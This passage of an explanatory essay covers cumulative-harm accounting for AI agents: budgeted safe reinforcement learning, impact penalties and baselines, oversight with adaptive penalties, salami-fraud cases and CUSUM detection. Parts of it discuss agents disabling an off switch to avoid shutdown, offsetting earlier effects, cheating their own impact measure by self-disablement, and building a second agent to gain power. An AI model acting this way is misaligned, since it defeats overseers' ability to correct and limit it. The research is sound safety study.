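Several papers from 2026 turn a remaining budget into a limit on the next action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses the simplest method, dividing the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps. If the budget is B, the cost so far is C, and T − t steps remain, the limit on the next step is about (B − C) / (T − t). The method replaces any action that would exceed this limit with a safer one.

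If the shop applied this day by day to its $45,000 monthly limit, the assistant could give $1,500 of refunds on the first day. After an ordinary day of $1,200, the allowance would rise to $43,800 / 29, or $1,510. In the bad month, the assistant would stop on the first day after about 50 refunds, while a check on the monthly total alone stopped it on the fourth day after 1,500. But the daily limit would also stop it when a storm delayed a hundred parcels and every complaint was honest, even if the rest of the month was quiet.

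Tomashevskiy tested the method in four simulated driving tasks, where the cost was closeness to other vehicles. The average collision rate was 0.7%, compared with 8.2% for the same driving program without any safety check. The check also became stricter in heavy or changing traffic, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the running account. The guarantee assumes that the program estimates costs accurately and always has a safe alternative available. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) uses forecasts of changing conditions to decide how much of the budget to save for later, instead of dividing it equally.

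Tracking its budget exactly can lead an agent to exceed a limit on its average cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) allows an action if the least cost the agent can expect afterwards fits within the remaining budget. Suppose the limit is 5 and an action is equally likely to lead to a bad state, where the agent can't avoid a cost of 10, or a good state, where it can avoid all further cost. The least expected cost is 5, so the action is allowed. If the agent then carries its exact budget of 5 into the good state, it may incur a cost of 5 there. Its average cost would then be (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5, which exceeds the limit.

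Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by resetting the budget according to the state the agent lands in. Ignoring discounting, the new budget is the lowest expected cost from that state, plus any slack the agent had before the action. Here there was no slack, so the agent gets 10 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, which again average 5. The budget is now an allowance for future costs rather than a record of past ones. This method keeps the average within the limit but can be stricter than necessary.

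A record of the past can still help with an average limit if the agent doesn't know its world in advance. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) give a learning agent a running total of how far it is over or under its limit. The further over it is, the larger the penalty for going further. They prove that with high probability the total excess grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps therefore produce about ten times the excess, so the excess per step shrinks towards zero. They believe this is the first fast algorithm to achieve this rate for such a general class of problems. Altman's theorem still applies once the agent has finished learning, but until then the agent can use the running total to correct its mistakes.

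### What the result assumes

The budget theorem assumes that the agent learns how much damage each step did before choosing the next one. If the shop learns only weeks later which refunds were fraudulent, the assistant can't subtract the fraud in time. It might subtract an estimate instead, but then the limit applies only to the estimated damage. Someone must also have decided what counts as damage, which is difficult.

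It also assumes that harms add up. When a combination of actions causes the harm, as when an AI agent reads a confidential file and then emails a summary, the extra memory needed can still be tiny. A single yes-or-no entry for "has read something confidential" would be enough to forbid later emails. The agent also needs a separate number for each limit, so limits on money, files read and privacy loss require three.

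Finally, an agent needs a memory only if it has no other way to see the total. The agent in the left-right example needs one because the place it returns to looks the same every time. If each left turn knocked a brick out of a wall, the number of missing bricks would be visible in the present state, and a memoryless policy could follow the rule "go left unless three bricks are missing". The proof doesn't depend on where the number is stored, as long as the agent has it before each decision.

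### Looking instead of remembering

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, study how the world can serve as a memory. They define an artifact as an observation that proves the agent made some other observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees the folded page, she knows she has seen it unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one earlier observation from its record without getting worse at predicting the next observation.

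Martin and colleagues also trained simple programs to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, with or without a visible path. When the shortest path was visible, a program with 16 adjustable numbers per action did better than one with 64 that saw no path. Some, but not all, of the other paths also reduced the memory needed. The shortest path may have helped mainly because it showed the program where to go, not just where it had been. The researchers also tested paths that formed as the program moved, which is closer to leaving a trail of breadcrumbs.

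The theorem is less useful for a running account than it may seem, because a folded page proves only that something happened at least once, and an agent with a budget needs to know how much has happened. A car's fuel gauge and the shop's books do give amounts. A nurse who starts a shift with no memory of the last one can read the total dose from the ward chart. She doesn't have to remember the earlier doses because other nurses kept the account.

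Checking the current state of things can work better than remembering past actions, as with the haulier's slab. The shop's books also show the refunds made by all twenty copies of the assistant, not just one copy's. But checking only works if the actions leave a trace that lasts and that appears before it is too late. Inspecting a slab doesn't help if it looks sound until it breaks, and a smoker can't see how much risk she has already taken.

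Measuring the current state also shows the total effect from all causes, but the limit may apply only to the agent's own contribution. If the aim is to keep a river cool enough for fish, a thermometer is better than any factory's record of its own discharges. But if each factory has its own allowance, a warm river doesn't show which factory has exceeded it. To find out how much heat one factory has added, someone has to work out how warm the river would have been without it.

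## What should be counted, and compared with what?

The river without the factory is a baseline, meaning the course of events used for comparison. Anyone who keeps an account of an agent's effects has to choose a baseline and decide what to measure. AI researchers have studied both decisions in work on impact measures, penalties that discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires.

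With an impact measure, nobody has to list every possible harm in advance. The designer of a robot that carries boxes can forbid it to break vases, but won't think of everything else it might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

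Here d is the distance between the world as it is and the baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With a suitable β, a robot that saves a few seconds by walking through a vase loses more from the penalty than it gains, but a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette still gains overall because the reward for the omelette is large.

### Counting lost options

A simple choice for d is 0 if the agent could still get back to the baseline state and 1 if it couldn't. But then d is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest.

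Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, covers every state the agent might want to reach. R(x; s) is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the more easily the agent can get from state x to state s. The penalty is the average loss:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a room has two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four possible states. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach two of the states, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75.

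This penalty grows with the damage, but ever more slowly, because each broken vase halves the number of states left. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the other 99 adds slightly less than 0.5 in total. The agent therefore has less reason to hold back as the damage accumulates. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which could correct this if someone chose the weights well.

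Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look instead at how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses this penalty:

penalty(s, a) = sum over all goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

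The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The number λ works like β. Dividing by the scale, usually the sum of the Q_i for doing nothing, keeps penalties comparable between situations.

The goals can even be random. Broken equipment gets in the way of so many goals that as few as five random ones were enough to prevent a side effect in testing. For a running account, though, the choice of goals matters, so someone still has to decide what counts, even without writing a list of harms. For example, if the designer includes the goal "keep this vase whole" for each vase, every breakage counts the same, and a hundred count a hundred times as much as one.

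### One reservoir, three baselines

Suppose a reservoir holds 1,000 units of water at the start of a dry spell that lasts 100 steps. At each step, one unit evaporates and an agent pumps out another for nearby farms. At the end, the reservoir holds 800 units.

The starting-state baseline compares this with the original 1,000 units and gives a loss of 200. That figure includes the evaporation, so the agent could reduce its penalty by preventing changes it didn't cause, which researchers call interference. For example, if a town also drew water from the reservoir, the agent would gain by shutting off the town's supply.

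The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The reservoir would then hold 900 units, so the loss is 100, the amount the agent pumped. The agent can calculate this without remembering its pumping, as long as it knows the starting level, the number of steps and the rate of evaporation. But if the true rate is 1.1 units a step and the agent assumes 1, its account will be 10 units too high. A counter on the pump would give the right figure without a forecast.

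The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The last step lowers the reservoir from 802 units to 800. With the pump off for that step, the reservoir would have fallen to 801, so the loss is one unit, as it is at every other step. A memoryless agent can use this baseline because the comparison requires only the present state and a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

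| Baseline | Level used for comparison at step 100 | Loss at step 100 | Losses summed over all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1,000 | 200 | 10,100 |
| Inaction | 900 | 100 | 5,050 |
| Stepwise | 801 | 1 | 100 |

The sums differ so much because Krakovna and colleagues' formula applies the penalty at every step. Under the inaction baseline, the unit pumped at the first step counts 100 times and the unit pumped at the last step counts once, while the stepwise baseline counts each unit once. An agent that knows when its run will end therefore has little reason to save water near the end under the inaction baseline.

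Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car if the outcome were compared with a crash.

### When the steps add up to the total

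The stepwise losses in the reservoir sum to 100, the amount the agent pumped, so in this case adding up the penalties for single steps gives the right total. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, prove that a penalty of a particular form depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, give the formula:

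penalty for a step = γ × (distance from baseline after the step) − (distance before the step)

If the discount factor γ is 1 and the baseline is inaction, the penalties for the reservoir are 1 − 0, 2 − 1 and so on up to 100 − 99. They add up to 100, because the middle terms cancel. If the agent then pumps 60 units back, those steps have negative penalties and the total falls to 40.

Even a correct total doesn't limit the damage. If the agent gains 1.5 and loses 1 for each unit of water, every step is worth taking, no matter how many came before. To stay under a fixed limit in every run, the agent also needs to know how much of its budget remains.

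The sum also goes wrong if the designer ignores small effects. Suppose losses of up to two units carry no penalty. The stepwise loss is always one unit, so the agent drains 100 units unpenalized. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty would start at the third step. Squaring the losses has a similar effect, because it also penalizes small losses lightly. A hundred steps give a total penalty of 100 × 1² = 100, while a single comparison over the whole run gives 100² = 10,000.

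Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose the town's intake pipe runs dry when the reservoir falls below 850 units. At step 76, the level drops from 850 to 848 and the pipe runs dry. If the agent had skipped that step, evaporation alone would have lowered the level to 849, and the pipe would have run dry anyway. If we compare one step at a time, the agent never makes a difference to the pipe. But if it had never acted, the reservoir would still hold 924 units.

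Turner et al. and Krakovna et al. handle such cases with inaction rollouts. The agent predicts what will happen if it does nothing after its latest action, and compares this with what would happen if it had skipped that action too. Here, evaporation will take 100 units in all, so the pipe will not run dry as long as the agent pumps no more than 50. The 51st unit lowers the predicted final level from 850 to 849, and the agent receives the whole penalty for the dry pipe at that step.

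Rollouts also catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after it is dropped from a tall building. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at the first step, a one-step comparison shows little change and gives a penalty of 1, because the agent could have waited and disabled it at the second step. Comparing the action with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the discount factor they used, γ = 0.996.

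### Results in simple worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, and the agent should reach its goal without taking the dish away. In the Vase world, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks, and should then leave it alone. In the Box world, it has to move a box without pushing it into a corner for good. These were the results for relative reachability and attainable utility:

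| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Four of six versions fail | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

When the agent failed in the Vase world, it took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so letting it break brought the world closer to the baseline. This is offsetting, which means undoing or compensating for an earlier effect so that the total effect returns towards zero. The simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed in the Box world under all three baselines.

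These tests are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what is safe. For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer actually wanted. A designer who had such a measure would have little need for an impact penalty. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

### When should an agent undo what it has done?

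In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommended a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, instead of one that restarts at each step. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the vase also breaks in the baseline, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the vase stays whole, so the agent still has a reason to close the door.

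*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's online name) gives a more dangerous example. An agent driving a car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is what happens by default, so the agent would probably be penalized again for stopping. An account that includes penalties for predicted harms should therefore cancel a penalty if the agent prevents the harm.

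However, a baseline that gives the agent a reason to close the door also gives it a reason to put the vase back on the belt. Saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while the open door was only a by-product. Vika suggests using the task reward to make this distinction, by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact instead of once for picking it up.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to protect the finished task may also lead the agent to ignore the harm that task causes. Many tasks, such as pumping water, have no finished state. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

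Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. This would protect the vase, but Vika recommends it only when rewards are rare. In the reservoir example, an agent that earned a reward for every unit it pumped would restart its baseline at every step, so the loss of 100 units would disappear from its account.

Naiff and Goel think the age of an effect matters too. They see little danger in an agent undoing something it did recently, but people may have come to rely on older changes. For example, if an agent drained a marsh ten years ago and people have since built houses there, it shouldn't restore the water just to clear its account.

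### Can an agent cheat its own measure?

In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the stepwise baseline makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would accept a penalty now to restrict its own later choices. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button and receives a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. Each step towards the blue button changes its distance from the red one, so the robot is penalised at every step. But suppose its last step to the red button must be south, and it can disable its ability to move south for a while. It receives one penalty for doing so. After that, the earliest time it could reach the red button is fixed, wherever it walks, so it can go to the blue button without further penalties.

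The robot had no reason to go to the red button, so it gives up no ability it would have used. One reply is that the problem comes from making the penalty depend on what the agent can do, not from the stepwise baseline, since the same trick can work under the other two baselines. If the penalty depended only on the water level in a reservoir, the agent would gain nothing by disabling itself. Another reply is that the inconsistency disappears if the model treats "unable to move south" as part of the state of the world. This is formally correct, but the agent still has the same reason to disable itself.

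Measuring an agent's abilities has other drawbacks. TurnTrout, another commenter on Vika's post, noted that the penalty would miss a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because the agent's own options would hardly change. Naiff and Goel add that an agent penalised for gaining power may be able to build a second agent to gain it instead. It therefore seems better for a running account to count things in the world directly, such as water, money or files, wherever someone can say in advance what matters.

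### May good effects cancel bad ones?

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown can do more than one that is switched off, so penalising only losses would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, agents under the inaction baseline disabled an off switch when penalised only for losses, but left it alone when penalised for any change. The disadvantage of penalising any change is that the agent is also penalised for improving things. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and penalises only changes for the worse.

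Whether improvements should earn credit depends on the kind of improvement. Returning 60 units of water to the reservoir reduces the loss itself, so subtracting them is reasonable if nothing irreversible happened while the water was low. If the pipe ran dry for a week, pumping the water back doesn't make up for that week. Credit for a different kind of good is harder to justify. If the online shop's assistant could set profits from extra sales against its refunds, $10,000 of profit would let it grant $55,000 of refunds before reaching its $45,000 limit, even though the sales have no bearing on whether the refunds were justified. Keeping separate totals for harm done, harm undone and other benefits avoids this, and lets a manager decide which to combine.

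People may also use good deeds as an excuse. Psychologists call it moral licensing when someone behaves well and then behaves worse than they otherwise would. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one version of the theory, in which good deeds are like deposits in a bank account that a person can later spend on bad ones. The paper compares this to buying carbon offsets before polluting, which doesn't make the pollution itself any less harmful.

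The evidence for moral licensing has weakened. The first meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, according to *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025). With an effect that large, a random person who had just done something good would behave worse than a random person who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to −0.05.

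Replications have also been disappointing. Xiao and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which people first had the chance to choose an outstanding Black or female job candidate and then said whom they would prefer for another job. Among 932 participants, the effect was close to zero for race (0.02 to 0.08) and opposite to the predicted direction for gender (−0.50 to −0.38). A multi-site replication of another experiment by the same original researchers found an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.87 among men in the original.

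Rotella and colleagues suggest that the mixed results may depend on whether other people are watching. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found an effect of 0.65 when other people were watching and 0.13 when nobody was. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and −0.01. This suggests that people behave worse after a good deed mainly when others have seen it, perhaps because they can then lose a little of their reputation without much harm. The comparison is between different experiments, so something other than the audience could explain the difference.

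None of these experiments gave people a written account of their good and bad deeds, so they are only indirect evidence about running accounts. They give little reason to worry about a private tally, but more reason for caution about a record that others see and that shows good deeds as credit.

### From impact measures to calibrated conservatism

Impact measures have been hard to use outside simple worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), which extends attainable utility preservation to larger simulations, notes that the computation needed to calculate reachability grows with the square of the number of states, so a world with 1,000 states has a million pairs to check. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method prevented every side effect in a puzzle with two boxes, but the exact version ran out of memory with three. An approximate version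 left about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing measures are unsuitable for regulating advanced agents because they require the agent to observe the full state of the world. By October 2026, side-effect avoidance had appeared as background in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools. The basic idea still exists, but in a different form.

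Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the agent's abilities with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. Each overseer scores the action the agent proposes and a harmless default action, such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between the two scores, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of:

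usefulness − λ × Δ

Turner and colleagues used a fixed λ. Overman and Bayati update it after every step, according to how much harm (the loss, from 0 to 1) the step did:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss per step the designer will accept, and η sets how fast λ changes. Adding up the updates shows that λ equals its starting value plus η × (total loss so far − α × number of steps). The comparison with the default action is made separately at each step, but λ is a running account of losses above the permitted rate.

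If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe steps cancel one loss. Overman and Bayati tested these settings in a text adventure game in which people had labelled the unethical choices, with ten runs of 100 steps. Without a penalty, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average game score was 54. With a target of 10%, the violation rate fell to 10.9% and the score to 49. With a target of 5%, they fell to 6.2% and 39.5.

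They also prove that the average loss after t steps is at most α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / t, where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is a value high enough that the agent always chooses the default action. If λ̄ were 1 and λ₀ were 0, this bound would be 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.0511 after 10,000.

This account lets good behaviour cancel bad, which can go too far. A thousand safe steps would lower λ by 5, and it would then take 53 losses to raise λ back to where it started. In a separate test on software repairs, Overman and Bayati didn't let λ fall below zero. Good behaviour could then offset past losses but not future ones, which seems a sensible rule for any account that allows offsetting.

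Overman and Bayati say that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and needs a default action that does no harm. The method also limits the rate of harm, not the total. If an agent drained one unit from a reservoir of 1,000 at one step in twenty, it would stay within a 5% target but empty the reservoir in 20,000 steps. λ rises only in response to detected losses, and small losses are difficult to detect when the water level already fluctuates.

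## How is a small, steady loss told apart from noise?

Thieves exploit the same difficulty. In a salami fraud, someone steals amounts so small that the victims don't notice or don't bother to complain. In the best-known version, which may never have happened, a bank's programmer makes the computer round every customer's interest down to the nearest cent and send the leftover fractions to his own account. Rounding down takes half a cent on average, so 100,000 accounts with monthly interest would yield only $500 a month. *The Salami Technique*, on the fact-checking site Snopes, quotes a description of this scheme from Thomas Whiteside's book *Computer Capers* (1978), which presents it only as something criminals might do. The article also repeats a legend about a programmer who paid odd cents into an account under the invented name Zwana, the last in the alphabet, and lost his job when the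 company decided to honour the holders of its first and last accounts.

### How real cases came to light

In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a court to stop a group that it accused of putting over $10 million of false charges on more than 1.3 million bank cards. According to the FTC's *Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the charges ranged from 20 cents to $10 and appeared under the names of over a hundred fake companies. The FTC thought the group kept the charges small to avoid the card companies' fraud checks, much as some people split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. The court froze the defendants' assets until a trial, but these are allegations, not court findings.

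The group usually charged each card only once, so a cardholder with a perfect running account would have found one false entry, for about $8 on average. Only someone who could look across many cards could see the total. The FTC had received over 1,000 complaints, roughly one for every 1,300 cards, and they led back to the same set of fake companies. When it announced the case, the FTC said that more than 1,800 law-enforcement agencies could search the database where it keeps such complaints.

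Complaints are a weak signal of small losses because few victims notice them. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Inc21.com Corporation et al*, a case about unwanted charges on phone bills, the court relied on a survey of 1,087 supposed customers. Nearly 97% had not agreed to buy anything, and only 5% knew the company was billing them. The company and its owners had to repay $38 million, according to American Banker's *Court Orders $38 Million Restitution In Cramming Case*.

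James Bagarozzo, a parking meter mechanic in Buffalo, New York, stole $210,000 in quarters between 2003 and 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former City of Buffalo Employee Sentenced for Stealing Hundreds of Thousands*. He had rigged more than 75 meters so that he could reach the coins. Spread evenly, the theft was about five quarters per meter per working day, which is easy to mistake for a slow day. Newsday reported that the parking commissioner became suspicious when the city's new electronic pay stations took in much more than the old meters. Investigators then filmed Bagarozzo stealing.

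The city probably lost more than that. Two of his colleagues stole about $84,000 between them, and the U.S. Department of Justice later reported that meter revenue had risen by over $700,000 since the thieves left. Some of the rise may have had other causes.

Checking single transactions can fail completely if the thief knows what the inspectors will check. In 1998, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four people over petrol pumps that delivered less than they displayed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up* put the loss at about $1 per driver and $1 million in a year. The pumps were accurate at exactly one, five and ten gallons, the amounts inspectors routinely tested. Kabay's *Salami Fraud* recounts that some drivers complained they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold. Undercover inspectors responded by buying odd amounts.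 The Los Angeles Times' *Area Gas Pump Survey Shows No Tampering* counted 140 altered meters at 12 stations, and a station owner and his brother pleaded guilty in 1999.

The drivers and the parking commissioner both compared two records that ought to agree, which accountants call reconciliation. Even a tiny mismatch can be worth pursuing. Kabay describes how Cliff Stoll, who worked at a laboratory in Berkeley, investigated a difference of 75 cents between two systems that recorded computer use and discovered an intruder who had been altering the records.

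But reconciliation only helps if someone takes the mismatch seriously. Kabay also quotes a report about a restaurant worker who made his till record $2.99 items as one cent and kept the difference. His managers blamed the equipment and learned the truth only when he boasted about it. These individual cases show that reconciliation can find losses that checks on single transactions had missed for years, but they don't show how often it works, because they can't include frauds that nobody discovered.

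### Why adding up helps

Suppose the online shop's refunds average $1,200 a day with a standard deviation of $200, so about two days in three fall between $1,000 and $1,400. Then a group of customers starts claiming an extra $100 a day for parcels that did arrive. Nobody could spot this from one day's total. Over several days, though, the false claims always raise the total, while the ordinary ups and downs partly cancel. After n days the false claims have added $100 × n, but the typical random variation has grown only to $200 × √n. Both are $400 after four days, but after a hundred days the false claims have added $10,000 and the typical variation is $2,000.

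The simplest method would be to add up each day's difference from $1,200 and raise an alarm when the sum gets too large. But the sum wanders even if nobody cheats. After 400 days it will typically be about $4,000 above or below zero, so it will eventually cross any fixed alarm level by chance.

The statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, explains it as two changes to the simple sum:

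S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

Here x(t) is the latest value's difference from normal, measured in standard deviations, and S starts at zero. The test subtracts an allowance, k, at every step, and h is the alarm level. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the shop's allowance is $50 a day and its alarm level is $1,600.

Suppose refunds on the first three days are $1,300, $1,150 and $1,400. The first day is $100 above normal, so subtracting the $50 allowance leaves S at $50. The second day is $50 below normal, which would take S to 50 − 50 − 50 = −$50, so the test resets it to zero. The third day is $200 above normal, so S rises to $150.

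The allowance stops S from drifting upwards on days without false claims, when it tends to fall by $50 and stays near zero. With $100 of false claims a day, S tends to rise by $50 a day. Without the reset, S could fall far below zero during a quiet period, and later false claims would take longer to detect. Overman and Bayati update λ by the same formula when they stop it from falling below zero, with their permitted rate of loss in place of k.

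### How much faster the test is

The obvious alternative is to check each day separately and flag any total more than three standard deviations above normal, or $1,800 for the shop. Without the extra $100, a day has a 0.135% chance of exceeding that threshold, so a false alarm comes about once in 741 days. With the extra $100, the average rises to $1,300, and the threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations above it. A day then has a 0.62% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the check takes 1/0.0062, or about 161 days, on average to raise an alarm.

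The cumulative test's average time to an alarm is harder to calculate, but SAS, a statistical software company, publishes a standard table. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the test takes an average of 28.76 steps to raise an alarm for a shift of half a standard deviation, and 736.78 steps when nothing has changed. So it catches the false claims in an average of 29 days instead of 161, with almost the same rate of false alarms, and the shop loses about $2,900 before the alarm instead of $16,100.

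| False claims per day | Average days to an alarm, single-day check | Average days to an alarm, cumulative test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 741 | 737 |
| $50 | 336 | 84 |
| $100 | 161 | 29 |
| $200 | 44 | 11 |
| $600 | 2 | 3.5 |

The gap is just as wide when both methods test for falls as well as rises. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives 155 steps to detection for the single-value check, with a false alarm every 370 steps. The SAS table gives 29 steps for the cumulative test, with a false alarm every 368.

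The single-day check catches large jumps sooner, as the last row of the table shows, so people often run both checks. The best value of k depends on the size of loss they most want to catch. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof that a test with k set to half the size of a shift detects that shift sooner, on average, than any other test with the same rate of false alarms.

Bourazas also demonstrates the test on simulated data, in which the average rose by a little under half a standard deviation after the tenth sample. None of the next ten samples was more than three standard deviations above normal (the highest was 2.90), but the cumulative test, with an alarm level of about 5.6, went off at the third of them. Such an early alarm was lucky, since the SAS figures imply that a test with those settings would take about 20 samples on average.

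A single shop can easily tolerate one false alarm in two years. A payment company that ran the same test on 1,000 shops would get more than one a day, and would need either a higher h, which delays detection, or staff to investigate the alarms.

### What the test needs

The person who sets up the test has to know the normal level. If the normal level is $1,200 a day but the shop enters $1,250, false claims of $100 a day will look like $50, and the average time to catch them will rise from 29 days to 84. If it enters $1,150, days without false claims will look $50 too high and will set off a false alarm every 84 days on average.

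Each difference also needs a plus or minus sign. Suppose a shopkeeper notes each evening only that the till was "$5 out". If it was $5 over on half the days and $5 short on the others, the cause is probably careless counting, whereas being $5 short every day suggests theft. The notes and their total would be the same in both cases.

Someone must also choose whether to test for values that are too high or too low. The shop tests for refunds that are too high, but Buffalo would have needed to test for parking meter takings that were too low. A test in the wrong direction is almost useless. In an example from Bourazas, a test with a false alarm every 200 steps takes about 970 steps to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the opposite direction. Running one test in each direction solves this but doubles the number of false alarms.

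The figures in the tables hold only if each day's variation is independent of the day before. Refunds probably don't meet this condition, because a storm that delays parcels on Monday will still be causing complaints on Wednesday. In an example from Bourazas, half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, and the average time between false alarms falls from 200 steps to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day from the days before it and run the test on the prediction errors.

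### When the normal level moves

The test can miss a steady loss if the normal level is updated to keep up with changes in the business. Suppose the shop defines the normal level as the average of the previous 30 days. When the false claims of $100 a day begin, they gradually enter the average, and after 30 days they count as normal. Leaving random variation aside, S climbs to about $400, far below the alarm level of $1,600, and then falls back to zero.

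A loss that grows slowly is even harder to detect. If false claims start at $1 a day and rise by $1 every day, the latest day's loss is never more than $15.50 above the average of the previous 30 days. That is less than the $50 allowance, so an alarm would come only by chance. After a year the shop is losing $365 a day and has lost $66,795 in all. With the normal level fixed at $1,200, the test would have raised an alarm by about day 107, after a loss of $5,778. Stepwise baselines have a similar problem, because each comparison starts from a world that already includes the earlier damage.

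Keeping the normal level fixed doesn't work well either, because a shop that doubles its sales will have more legitimate refunds. The shop could instead track refunds per hundred parcels, which shouldn't rise just because sales do. A comparison with something the thief can't affect is better still. Buffalo's past parking revenue would have been a poor guide, because one of the thieves had been stealing since 2002, so years of "normal" revenue were already reduced by the thefts. The new pay stations showed the commissioner how much parking should earn when nobody was stealing the coins.

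### The auditors' rule on small errors

International Standard on Auditing 450 requires auditors to list the errors they find, except clearly trivial ones, and to decide whether the uncorrected errors are material, alone or together. Errors are material if they are large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. Suppose an auditor sets the limit at $60,000 and finds six errors of $15,000, all of which make profit look higher. Each error is well below the limit, but together they come to $90,000, so the company has to correct some of them or risk an unfavourable report. Because the list records each error and not just the total, the auditor can also see that all six overstate profit, which may be a sign of bias.

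Errors can build up over several years too. Suppose a company overstates its inventory by a further $20,000 each year for five years. Each year's profit is only $20,000 too high, but by the end the accounts show $100,000 of inventory that doesn't exist. Some American companies used to look only at the new error in each year's profit, so they could leave such a sum uncorrected indefinitely. In 2006, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, told companies in Staff Accounting Bulletin 108 to measure both the year's new error and the accumulated one, and to correct the accounts if either is material. Looking only at the accumulated error wouldn't be enough, because writing off the whole $100,000 in the sixth year would correct the inventory figure but make that year's profit $100,000 too low.

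## What do the laws on splitting bank deposits require, and how have they worked?

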